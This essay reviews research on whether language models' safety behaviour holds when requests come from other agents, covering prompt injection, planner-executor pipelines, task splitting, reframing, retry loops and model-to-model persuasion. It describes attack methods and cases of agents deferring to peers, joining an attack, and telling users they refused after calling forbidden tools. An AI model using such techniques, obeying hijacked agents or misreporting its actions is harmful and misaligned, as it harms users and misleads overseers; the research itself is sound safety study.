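# Does safety behaviour hold when language models talk mainly to other models?

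## How models learn caution, and what changes when another model is speaking

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word based on the text so far, picks one, and repeats. After its first round of training, on an enormous body of writing, a model will continue a cake recipe or a blackmail letter equally well. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. Part of this later work is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and act with caution. A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request as harmful. Researchers usually test for this by sending the model a batch of harmful requests and measuring the compliance rate, which is the share it carries out.

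For most of their short history, these assistants took requests from people, but requests increasingly come from other models. Many models now work as agents, using tools such as a terminal, email or a browser over many steps, and agents pass work to one another. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes how agents in Claude Code, the company's programming tool built on its Claude models, increasingly hand parts of a job to subagents, which they start and instruct. A subagent can finish its whole task without reading a sentence that a person typed. Whether caution learned in dialogue with people carries over to subagents depends a good deal on exactly what the model learned.

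### What safety training consists of

Developers first train a model to imitate sample dialogues written by people. In one, someone might ask for a forged prescription and the assistant declines. Training on these dialogues makes the model more likely to produce replies like the assistant's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes these training conversations as lists of messages in which the model plays only one participant, the assistant.

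Sample dialogues cover only what somebody thought to write down, so developers add ratings. The model writes two answers to the same conversation, a person picks the better one, and a separate reward model learns to predict such picks. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual formulation the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer with a two-point lead has about an 88% chance of being preferred. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to shift the assistant towards high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition* that OpenAI's first Model Spec supplied guidelines for it.

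Human ratings are slow and expensive, so a developer can have a model do some of the rating by comparing answers against written principles, or can train directly on the document that contains them. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out such principles for Anthropic, which gives the text a large role in training. Askell and Carlsmith spend much of it explaining their reasons, because they want the model to be able to work out a rule when nobody has written one.

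The reward model scores an answer within its conversation, and in most of those conversations the request comes from a person or something that writes like one. But models already write some of the hostile messages used in training. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for teaching models which instructions take priority, uses an attacker model to write them. The difference between training on humans and use among models is therefore not clear-cut. Models have seen plenty of machine-written text in training, but until recently they had much less practice with text that openly came from another agent passing on a task.

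### The slots a model reads

A model cannot directly see who sent a message. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe its input as a single stream of text, which special markers divide into sections called roles. The system role holds the standing instructions of whoever runs the service, and the user role holds what the user types. The tool role holds material such as web pages the model fetched or the output of commands it ran, and the assistant role holds the model's own earlier replies. OpenAI splits the system role in two, so that its own system messages outrank those of developers who build products on its models. The application, rather than the model, assigns each message its role.

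The slots are also ranked. *IH-Challenge* describes the ranking as a procedure that starts with every response the model could give and removes those that violate the system message, then those that violate the developer's message, the user's message and the tool results, in that order. The model should ignore any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If the system message demands French, and the user asks for English in under fifty words, the model should answer in under fifty words of French. OpenAI ranks its root rules above all the slots, so no message can override them. These rules are mostly prohibitions on things like catastrophic or direct physical harm.

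No slot is set aside for messages from another model. The assistant slot holds the receiver's own words, so another agent's message usually goes in the user slot or the tool slot. OpenAI defines the user slot as the place for what end users type, but also as a "catch-all" for other material the model should see, which could include another agent's orders. A message in the user slot carries a user's authority, while one in the tool slot carries none unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some. The receiver also cannot check whether a message in the user slot came from a user. OpenAI points out that a model inside somebody else's application cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

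OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had this problem. According to GitLab's February security advisory *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026), the program stored messages between agent sessions in the user slot without recording their origin, so the receiving model could mistake them for the user's own instructions.

Software can do better by identifying the sender. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that Claude Code tells a receiving agent when a message came from another Claude session, and that a teammate cannot give consent on the user's behalf. This protection seems to have been added in an update, since Context Studios' *Claude Code 2.1.166* quotes a changelog entry under which relayed messages "no longer carry user authority".

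Correctly labelling the source of a message may also affect a model less than designers hope. Ye and colleagues built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model has assigned to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical web text inside different role markers, so that only the markers differed. Then they took 200 real conversations and put the user's words inside tool markers. In four open models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that this was user text, so style outweighed the marker. The four models are mid-sized, and the probes measure an internal signal rather than whether the model obeys the text. Still, if larger models work the same way, a message from another agent that reads like a user's request will register as one, whatever its marker.

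Another problem is that models learn only a handful of ranks, and a team of agents may need many more. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group chat in which administrators, moderators and ordinary members all share the role of "user". When the prompt spelled out up to twelve ranks, frontier models handled only about 40% of the tasks correctly, even though nobody was trying to trick them.

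### One request by four routes

Suppose the request is for an email that impersonates a bank and gets its customers to type their passwords into a fake page.

When a person types a request for a harmful email into a chat window, it arrives in the user slot, which safety training covers better than any other case. The model may also have hints about who is asking, from the person's tone, earlier questions or an unprompted excuse. If the person keeps rewording the request until the model writes the email, the wording that worked is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

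An agent might instead find the request in a file while summarising a folder for its user, so the text arrives in the tool slot. The agent has two reasons not to comply, since the email is harmful and the file's author has no standing to ask for anything. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to make a model obey someone who is not its principal by placing instructions in material it reads. A principal is a party whose instructions the model should follow, such as its developer, the business deploying it or its user.

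A jailbreak concerns what a model does, while a prompt injection concerns whom it obeys, though people often confuse the two terms. A user might ask a model to "forward the latest invoice to this address" on any working day. The request becomes theft only when a stranger wrote it, so training a model to recognise harmful content doesn't help it with a sentence like that. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two by rank. In a jailbreak, a user's instruction overrides the safety instructions above it, and in a prompt injection, a tool result overrides the user. Usage varies, and Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as a prompt injection when the user's text imitates a higher role.

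In the third route, the request comes from a planner, a model that breaks a task into steps for another model, the executor, to carry out. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers, describes a version in which a root agent creates subagents, gives each its initial task and can send more work later. A planner might forward the bank email whole, or it might split the job so that one executor writes a polite notice about account security, another builds a sign-in page and a third writes a script for bulk mail. Honest companies request all three every day, and the executor often cannot check what its piece is for. In Claude Code's agent teams, for example, a new teammate receives the project's files and a starting prompt from the lead agent, but none of the lead's conversation.

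The planner acts for a principal, so an executor that ignored it would be useless. But the planner may have misunderstood the user. It may also have been hijacked by a document, in which case an outsider's instruction reaches the executor through a trusted channel. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) lists as an open problem how the authority a user grants an agent should pass to the subagents it starts.

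The remaining kind of sender is a peer, an agent with no stated authority over the receiver. A peer might write that the campaign needs a customer email by noon and ask the receiver to draft it. Anthropic describes messages between Claude sessions as text that one Claude writes to another, never the sender's history or files, so the receiver again gets the request without its background. The peer may be hostile, hijacked, or passing on an earlier message in good faith, and the wording can be identical in each case. If the message arrives unlabelled in the user slot, the receiver cannot tell the peer from the user. A label lets the receiver discount the sender's authority, but it still has to judge whether to draft the email.

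### Three shifts that tend to arrive together

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model gets in training and those it gets in use. Here, P is the distribution of everything the model reads before it answers in training, and Q is the same distribution in use. Training lowers the average rate of bad answers over P but does not directly limit the rate over Q. If many of the inputs in Q were very rare in P, the rate over Q depends on how the model generalises. When a company replaces its chatbot with a team of agents, the inputs change in three ways at once, and it is easy to mistake the effects of one change for those of another.

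One change is the move from chat to tool use, which Li and Zhao argue alters what harm consists of. In a chat the harm lies in the text, so a model can in principle learn to recognise it. When an agent deletes a record, the harm depends on whether the action stays within the authority the user granted, and they hold that this authority appears nowhere in what the model reads. They conclude that training cannot make actions safe and that an outside mechanism has to check them. The premise looks too strong as a general claim, because an application can write the user's permissions into the system message, where the model can read part of what the user authorised. But their point holds in the many cases where nobody has written the permissions down.

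Tool use also creates pressure to break safety rules. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, observe that safety research has mostly tested models in conversation, where a model loses nothing by refusing. They give an agent a rule against flying and a meeting it can only reach in time by air, so it must break the rule or report failure. In a preliminary study, their agents followed fewer of their constraints once tasks ran past fifty steps or tools began to fail, even though no second model was involved.

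Another change is from a human speaker to a model speaker. In its pure form, the task, tools and request stay the same. Even then, the model may write differently from a person, and the application may or may not label the speaker as a model. A test can vary the writing style and the label separately.

The last change is from a single exchange to a long-lived group. An agent in such a group reads hundreds of messages, keeps notes, and sees what others have done without consequence. Anderson argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that safe members often do not make a safe group, because the group can lack a property that every member has, or gain a dangerous ability that no member has alone. Harm may then come from the combined effect of many acts that a careful reader would approve individually.

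An experiment that compares a chatbot answering a person with an executor answering a planner changes both the speaker and the setting, so a higher compliance rate in the executor can't show whether the speaker made the difference. Good behaviour with one kind of message is also a poor predictor of good behaviour with another. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) cites a finding from *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which covered 37 model variants, that the models that reliably put system messages above user messages were not reliably the ones that withstood conflicting instructions in tool results.

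### The case for transfer and the case for erosion

The argument for transfer is that refusal depends on the content of a request. A phishing email does the same damage whether a teenager, a planner or a web page asked for it, and Li and Zhao, despite their doubts about actions, accept that harmful text is "equally harmful whoever asked". If training taught the model to recognise the email as harmful, the sender should not matter. OpenAI's root rules are written this way, since they bind regardless of rank. Askell and Carlsmith give a reason to expect the same in practice. They describe Anthropic's present understanding as being that judgement plus a few well-explained rules tends to generalise better than rules imposed without reasons, and that even narrow training broadly affects a model's picture of what kind of thing it is. But if narrow training spreads like this, a habit of obeying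 a lead agent could spread too.

Safety behaviour might erode between models for several reasons, each of which leads to different predictions. Harmful requests in training tend to include human cues such as a grudge, a pretext or a plea, whereas a planner's message reads like a work ticket. If a model learned to refuse partly by recognising suspicious people, it would find fewer of those cues in the planner's message. Trust in other agents would have an effect even if the wording stayed the same, because the prompt presents the agents as one team serving one user, so a request from another agent looks as if somebody has already approved it.

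A harmful request can also be reframed, or reworded as ordinary operational work. Planners can do this without intending to deceive, since breaking a task into steps means rewriting it. Social pressure could come from repetition, rank, or seeing others go ahead. Jiang and Tang include social pressure in their scheme, but it comes from users who plead or insist, and it remains to be shown that other agents have the same effect. In Anderson's account of the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, though, one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

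Learned deference has a different origin from all of these. Developers now train models to serve as subagents under an orchestrator, and Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important part in making its agents defer to other agents. If so, the model obeys in situations that resemble its training, and the problem is what that training taught it, not a failure to generalise.

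| Hypothesis | Comparison that tests it | Result in its favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer | The same harmful request, word for word, from a person and from a model | Compliance rates match across many kinds of harm |
| Missing human cues | A model's request with and without the tone and personal detail of a human one | Compliance falls when the cues return, whoever the stated sender is |
| Trust in colleagues | The same words from a teammate and from an unknown agent | Compliance is higher for the teammate |
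| Reframing | Plain and operational wording, each from a person and from a model | Compliance rises with the operational wording, for both senders |
| Social pressure | One request against repeated requests, or one peer against several | Compliance climbs with the number of turns or peers |
| Learned deference | One model before and after training as a subagent | Compliance rises for planners and stays flat for users |

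The case for transfer is harder to prove because it predicts no difference between senders, and a small study can easily miss a real one. With 100 requests from each sender, compliance rates of 5% and 10% are less than one and a half standard errors apart, so a real doubling could be mistaken for noise. A model that refuses every request, or none, cannot show a difference. Both cases can also be true of the same model, if caution about harmful text transfers and caution about actions does not. Such a model would refuse to write the bank email for any of the four senders, but would still delete a customer's account because a planner put it on the task list.

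## Controlled comparisons: the same harmful request from a person and from a model

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of whether safety behaviour transfers, in which a model receives the same harmful request from a person and from another agent and nothing else changes. Each of the closest studies changed something besides the sender, such as the wording, the standing instructions or the tools, so its results are hard to interpret without knowing the effect of that other change.

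### Eighteen models and three routes

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to get agents to install malware that gives an attacker control of a computer. They used the same malware each time but delivered the instruction to run it by three routes. On the direct route, the attacker typed the instruction as the user. On the document route, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent looked for the answer in a file where the attacker had hidden the instruction. On the peer route, one agent read the poisoned file and passed the instruction to a second agent, which could run it in a terminal.

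Of the 18 models, 17 (94.4%) ran the malware when instructed directly, 15 (83.3%) when the instruction came through a document, and all 18 when a peer asked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents by default, and that safety training has mostly dealt with people. But the difference between a person and a peer comes from one model, Meta's Llama 4, which refused the direct instruction and then obeyed a peer.

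The scoring makes the models look more alike than they are. Lupinacci and colleagues wrote six versions of the malicious prompt, ran each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once. If a model runs the malware on 20% of attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in 18 independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^18, or about 98%. A model that runs it on 80% of attempts has nearly the same chance of being counted as vulnerable. An attacker who can keep trying may only care about one success, but the measure can't show whether a request from a peer model works more often than one from a person.

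An earlier version of the paper reported very different figures. In it, eight models refused the direct instruction but obeyed the peer, and only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all three routes. The current version has an appendix listing every model's result on every prompt, which allows a more detailed count.

| What the count covers | Direct | Document | Peer |
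| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version: models that ran the malware | 7 of 17 | 9 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Current version: models that ran it at least once | 17 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Current version: pairs of model and prompt | 80 of 108 | 63 of 108 | 88 of 108 |

On the finer count, the peer route worked 81% of the time and the direct route 74%. The increase comes from four models that mostly resisted the direct route: Llama 4, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together they failed 6 times in 24 on the direct route and 18 times in 24 on the peer route. The other fourteen failed 74 times in 84 on the direct route and 70 in 84 on the peer route, and most of them had little room to get worse. Singling out models with low direct scores exaggerates the rise, because some of those scores will have been low by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a tripling.

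The routes probably do differ, at least for careful models. It is harder to tell whether the peer caused the difference, because the agent's standing instructions and the text around the command also changed. On the direct route, the instructions mentioned that user requests can contain commands, whereas on the peer route they said that other agents call on it "to complete specific operations", which comes close to an order to obey. The attacker's direct message was pushy and demanded immediate action, and one version used odd spelling. These features might make a careful model suspicious. In the peer exchange that Lupinacci and colleagues reproduce, the second agent received only the bare command. The first agent had in effect removed the warning signs, and their absence could explain the result as well as trust in a fellow agent could.

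The document and peer routes allow a better comparison because both start from the same kind of poisoned file. Adding a second agent raised the attack success rate from 58% to 81%. Trust may explain some of this increase too, but so may the division of labour. An agent that both reads the file and controls the terminal can see that the command has nothing to do with the user's question, whereas when the work is split, the agent with the terminal sees neither the file nor the question.

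A follow-up test on three models gave the opposite result. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the terminal with a tool that could only check whether a machine at a given address responds. An attacker could still smuggle a command through this tool on the direct and document routes. On the peer route the attack failed with all three models, because the second agent picked out the address and dropped the rest. When the agents had a tool with more options, the peer attack worked again. Whether a second agent filters out an attack or passes it on can therefore depend on what its tools let it do.

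### Taking a pipeline apart

A year later, Liu, Wang and colleagues set out to measure such changes separately in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026). They wrote 30 harmful requests, each in a plain and a reworded version. One plain request asks the model to transfer $5,000 to an attacker, and the reworded version asks it to process a vendor payment against an invoice number. They sent the requests to four executor models three times per condition, and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether each answer complied. The executors had no tools, so complying meant responding as if carrying out the request or writing detailed instructions.

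The experiment had five conditions. In two, the executor received the request directly, either plain or reworded. In another, a planner first turned the reworded request into steps, which the executor received as an ordinary user message. In the last two, the plain and reworded requests each went through a full pipeline, and the executor's standing instructions also included the statement that the planner "has validated and approved the following task".

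Liu and colleagues then took the differences between neighbouring conditions:

reframing = reworded request, direct − plain request, direct

planner = planner's steps as a user message − reworded request, direct

approval = reworded request, full pipeline − planner's steps as a user message

When these steps are added, the middle terms cancel, leaving the total difference between asking plainly and sending the reworded request through the pipeline. For GPT-4o-mini the sum is 43.3 + 21.1 − 23.3 + 2.2 = 43.3. The table shows this calculation for each of the four executors, with compliance rates in per cent and steps in percentage points.

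| Executor | Plain, direct | Reframing | Planner | Approval | Reworded, full pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | +21.1 | −23.3 | +2.2 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9 | +14.4 | +4.5 | +11.1 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 35.6 | +14.4 | −8.9 | +15.6 | 56.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8 | +7.8 | 0.0 | −16.7 | 8.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the planner for the first three executors, and GPT-4o-mini was the planner for Claude.

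Two large effects cancelled out for GPT-4o-mini, so comparing only the first and last figures in its row would suggest that the pipeline had no effect. Gemini was the safest of the four models when asked plainly, but its compliance rate more than quadrupled because all three steps raised it. Claude complied a little more often with reworded requests, then much less often once its instructions described the task as approved.

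With only 30 scenarios, the estimates for these steps are rough. None of the twelve is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and among the total effects only Gemini's is. To estimate the effect of reframing more precisely, Liu and colleagues added 84 scenarios adapted from existing benchmarks. Over all 114, reframing raised compliance by 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, all clearly statistically significant. For Claude the estimate was 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 5.6. The pipeline's total effect was less stable. On the added scenarios it was +10 points for Gemini, +2 for GPT-4o-mini, −4 for Claude and −6 for DeepSeek.

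The reframing effect doesn't require a second model, since the reworded request went straight to the executor as a user's message. Part of the rise may also come from models doing reasonable work on false information. An executor asked to pay an invoice can't tell that the invoice is fake, and a person in the same position would often pay it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some reworded requests may no longer read as harmful, and they did not have people check the pairs one by one.

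They attribute GPT-4o-mini's 23-point fall mainly to the planner refusing, which looks wrong. The fall is for reworded requests, and the Claude planner refused only 8.9% of those. Even if the executor would have complied with every request the planner refused, refusals could explain at most 8.9 of the 23 points. The rest must come from how the planner rewrote the tasks it accepted, perhaps because it added caveats, or from answers that the judge marked as ambiguous and so did not count as compliance.

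Refusal by the Claude planner mattered much more for the plain requests, 46.7% of which it turned down. GPT-4o-mini complied in 6.3% of cases when the planner refused and in 78.6% when it produced steps. The second figure is higher than the 64.4% for reworded requests without any planner. With 30 scenarios, 6.3% and 78.6% work out to 1 of 16 and 11 of 14. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a harmful task becomes more dangerous once a planner has accepted it. The planner may also have accepted the requests that looked least harmful, which GPT-4o-mini would have been more likely to accept anyway.

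The approval step comes closest to testing the effect of the sender, because the executor gets a planner's steps both times and only the framing differs. One executor hardly changed, two complied more and one complied less. But the framing presents the steps both as a planner's and as already checked. Liu and colleagues tried other wordings of the prompt on reworded requests in the full pipeline. A sceptical prompt that told the executor to evaluate the task independently cut GPT-4o-mini's compliance from 60.0% to 13.3% and DeepSeek's from 60.0% to 23.3%. A neutral prompt that only asked the executor to process the instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance to 70.0% and lowered DeepSeek's to 46.7%.

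One sentence in the prompt removed much of the executors' trust in planners, which suggests that this trust is not fixed. The result is encouraging for developers because changing a sentence is much easier than retraining a model. However, the comparison used only harmful tasks, so a prompt that made executors refuse every request would have scored even better.

The study also compared sending a plainly worded request straight to the executor with sending it through the full pipeline. With the pipeline, GPT-4o-mini's compliance fell from 43.3% to 31.1% and Claude's from 17.8% to 1.1% (one answer in ninety), while DeepSeek's rose from 35.6% to 43.3% and Gemini's from 8.9% to 37.8%. Gemini's pipeline complied with the plain request almost as often as with the reworded one. Rewording would therefore have gained an attacker very little, presumably because the planner's steps already read like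 ordinary work.

The total effect also depends on which model plans. For reworded requests with Gemini as executor, it was 66 points when Gemini planned and 30 when Claude planned. When the other models planned for themselves, the effect was 41 points for DeepSeek, 17 for GPT-4o-mini and −14 for Claude. A developer who tests only the executor would miss these effects.

The exact rates are less reliable than the directions of the effects. Liu and colleagues had other models judge a sample of 898 answers again. The original judge marked 47.7% of GPT-4o-mini's answers as compliance, while Gemini marked 25.5% and Claude 19.5%. On that smaller sample, GPT-4o-mini's reframing effect disappeared under the Claude judge, although DeepSeek's stayed between 13 and 16 points under all three judges. The executors are also small models that newer ones have since surpassed. The larger GPT-4o showed much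 the same pattern as GPT-4o-mini, with rates of 33.3% for plain requests, 61.1% for reworded ones and 38.9% in the pipeline.

### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking pieces

A planner can hide a task's purpose by splitting the task up, without rewording anything. The hackers that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used this trick on Claude in 2025. *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together* (Srivastav and Zhang, 2025) tested it with a single model playing three roles in turn. The first role splits a harmful question into innocuous ones, the second answers them one at a time, and the third combines the answers. The study ran 520 harmful prompts through six older models and compared the results with those from asking directly.

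When asked directly, the models produced forbidden content for between 4% and 26% of the prompts. With the three roles, they did so for between 78% and 95%. The rate for Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 4.2% to 93.9%, and the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 9.0% to 95.4%.

Srivastav and Zhang attribute this to each agent seeing only part of the task. That is true of the agent that answers the small questions, but the first agent receives the whole harmful question and, by their own description, the last one has the original question when it assembles the answer. So the same model that refused a question from a user complied twice, once when its role was to split the question and once when it was to merge the answers. The assigned role seems to have mattered at least as much as the missing context. The models were also weak. A well-known jailbreak that a person can paste into a chat window did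 just as well on one of them, at 92.7%, and got above 80% on three others.

Newer models vary more. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* spread harmful queries over several files and had subagents read some of them. It tested five models, with five ways of splitting the queries and two arrangements of agents. It reports that DeepSeek V3.2 had a mean score of 0.591 in its worst multi-agent condition, where higher is less safe. Qwen3.6-Plus remained safe in every condition. Gemma 4 became less safe when a single agent had to gather the pieces, but scored near zero whenever subagents were involved. A score near zero may mean that the model recognised the harmful request or that it failed to put the pieces together. Either way, splitting a task among agents does not reliably make a model less safe.

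An attacker can also exploit the division of labour between agents from outside. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, planted hostile content in material such as web pages and files. This content hijacked the messages that agents use to direct one another and steered the system to an agent that could run code. With GPT-4o the attack succeeded in 58 to 90% of trials, even where the individual agents refused harmful actions, so one agent's refusal protects the system only if the other agents treat it as final.

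Software that runs agents sometimes discards a model's refusal. These programs usually require answers in a fixed format and retry when they can't read one. Models tend to refuse in ordinary prose, which breaks the format. Suppose a model complies on 10% of attempts and otherwise refuses in a form the program can't read. If the program allows ten attempts, the chance that it ends up with a compliant answer is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though the model is as likely to refuse on the tenth attempt as on the first.

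Researchers put 11 open models through a version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders the subject to give a stranger stronger and stronger electric shocks. The experiment revealed a mechanical fault, separate from any effect of rank or persuasion. Each answer had to begin with a set word for pressing the button or refusing. Some models ignored the format when they refused, so the program discarded the answer and asked again, and the retry could produce a press. Models also went on to stronger shocks when the program deleted their comments from the conversation history and kept only the record of their actions, as agent software may do to save space. A pipeline can avoid the retry problem by stopping when it can't read an answer.

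### Tools without a second model

Some of the apparent effect of the sender may come from the tools that agents usually have, so it helps to look at cases where a model has tools but the request still comes from a person.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models user requests for data they should not access, such as patient records, along with mock tools that could fetch it. They recorded separately whether the model made a forbidden tool call and whether its final message refused. In some runs a model did both, telling the user that it had to protect the data after it had already called the tool that retrieved it. When the system message included an instruction to check that each action was authorised, this still happened in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and made a forbidden call in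 211 of those runs.

A few of these cases may be less serious than they sound, because any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, even if the model then declined to pass the data on. But a test that checked only the final message would have scored all 219 runs as safe.

Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to a reluctance to use tools at all, since it made no calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Excluding the runs without calls seems too harsh, because a model that properly refuses a harmful request makes no calls, so the best refusals are excluded too. To separate caution from general reluctance, one would need to know how often Claude used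 its tools on honest requests.

The study has no condition without tools, so it can't be used to measure the drop from chat to tool use. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an older experiment by Kumar and colleagues that comes closer. In it, a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat. However, people had reworded the agent's prompts, so this comparison also changed two things at once, the wording and the access to a browser.

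Results for prompt injection are similar. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 120 test cases around realistic workplaces, placing hostile text in instruction files, emails or web pages that an agent would come across during legitimate work. Attacks succeeded most often through instruction files and least often through web pages. The overall success rate was 40% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against GPT-5.1, with two open models in between. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. But Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65% of the cases where the attack sought it.

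Wei and colleagues say the models they tested refuse harmful requests in chat, but they ran no chat condition, and a hidden instruction in an email is a different test from an open request. Their figures therefore don't measure how much safety behaviour weakens outside chat. They do show that an agent working alone can fail about as often as the agents in the multi-agent studies, so a high failure rate in a team is weak evidence that working in a team caused the failures.

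Wei and colleagues ran a side experiment that comes closer to changing only the sender than most of the comparisons between people and models. In eight cases, they kept the hostile content identical and changed how the workplace files identified colleagues. Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted pieces of data when the files gave names, which matched the senders of the hostile emails, and 19 when the files gave only job titles. The colleagues were supposedly human and the sample is tiny, but recognising the sender made a large difference to how much a careful model leaked. If the same holds for agents, a hijacked teammate would be more dangerous than an unfamiliar agent.

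The software around the model may also affect safety. Wei and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in three agent frameworks and got success rates of 40.0%, 45.8% and 48.6%. They conclude that safety depends on the framework as well as the model, but with so few cases the 8.6-point gap may be due to chance.

A much larger experiment found little effect of this kind. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored over 60,000 answers from six leading models on tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three arrangements. In one, the model alternated between reasoning and acting; another used several agents. These two each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, and Gringras showed that both effects were within two points of zero, a margin fixed in advance.

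The third arrangement cut each question into parts, gave the parts to separate workers and merged their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, largely because many of the questions were multiple choice and the splitting step usually dropped the options. The workers therefore answered a different question from the one on the test. Elsewhere in the study, removing the options changed scores by roughly 5 to 20 points with only one agent.

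Gringras did not test harmful requests, so a model could keep its scores on all four tests and still follow a planner's request for malware. The effects also differed widely between models. When workers answered the sycophancy questions in parts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse than it did alone, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. A developer who relied on the average, or on results from a different model, could easily be wrong about whether their own model would do better or worse.

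## Conversation experiments: persuasion, rank and drift between two models

Most of the controlled comparisons sent a model one request and scored one answer. In a conversation, the sender can respond to a refusal, and everything the two models have written so far shapes what they write next. A model that refuses at first may give in to a later argument or defer to a speaker that outranks it. Long conversations can also drift so far from their starting point that a single exchange poorly predicts how they end.

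### Talking a model out of a refusal

*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model could talk another into writing a persuasive essay for a false claim. The six claims were that the earth is flat, that evolution is false, that people are not changing the climate, that vaccines are unsafe, that racial groups differ in innate intelligence, and that the Holocaust did not happen. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each played both persuader and target, which made nine pairings. Each pairing ran ten times per claim, for a total of 540 conversations.

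A short brief instructed the persuader to ask for the essay in its first message, make a new argument in each of the next three, and ask for a final version in the fifth. If the target kept refusing, the persuader was to recast the essay as the words of a fictional character who believed the claim. The persuader chose its own arguments and wording. The target's input looked like an ordinary chat with a user. A judge model counted a success if the target at any point wrote an essay defending the claim, even if it later took the essay back.

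The persuaders succeeded in 155 of the 540 conversations, or 29%. The table gives the success rate for each pairing across all six claims.

| Persuader | Grok as target | Qwen as target | Opus as target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% |

Opus was both the best persuader and the easiest target. It succeeded 12 points more often than the overall average of 29% as a persuader, and gave in 22 points more often than average as a target. Adding both differences to the average predicts a 63% success rate for Opus against a copy of itself, very close to the 65% that Nogueira and colleagues highlight. Copies therefore don't seem to have any special influence on each other.

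Whether the target wrote the essay depended more on the claim than on either model. Targets wrote the creationist essay in 59% of conversations and the flat-earth essay in 54%, but the essay against vaccines in 11% and the one denying the Holocaust in only one of 90. This is roughly what one would expect if refusal depends on the content of the request, since a flat-earth essay hurts hardly anyone. Some readers may wonder whether a model should refuse to write the flat-earth essay at all.

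Some of the low rates are due to the persuaders, which also had safety training. Qwen never asked for Holocaust denial in its opening message, and it asked for the essay on race in only 13 of 30 conversations. Grok always asked, and Opus nearly always did. Qwen's refusals are a clear case of caution holding between models, but they also make its conversations weak evidence of how well the targets would have resisted. The only Holocaust denial essay came from a conversation in which Qwen was the persuader, so either Qwen asked for it later or the judge made a mistake. No target wrote the essay in the 60 conversations on that topic in which Grok or Opus was the persuader.

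Opus also invented tactics that its brief did not mention. In one conversation it complained that "other AI systems routinely handle this exact request", and in another it argued that refusing to set out an argument stops readers from evaluating it. It is unclear whether these tactics worked. Both examples come from the fifth turn, and the last two turns together added only about two percentage points to the success rate. The second example comes from Opus's ten attempts to get Qwen to write the essay on race, all of which failed. The fictional character in the brief may have helped more, since Opus and Qwen used it reliably while Grok, the weakest persuader, rarely did.

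As a target, Opus sometimes compromised by writing a full-strength essay denying climate change but adding a note that the text was one-sided. It kept the note even when the persuader asked three or four times to remove it. The judge counted these essays as successes for the persuader, which seems fair if the worry is that someone will spread the essay, since they could easily delete the note.

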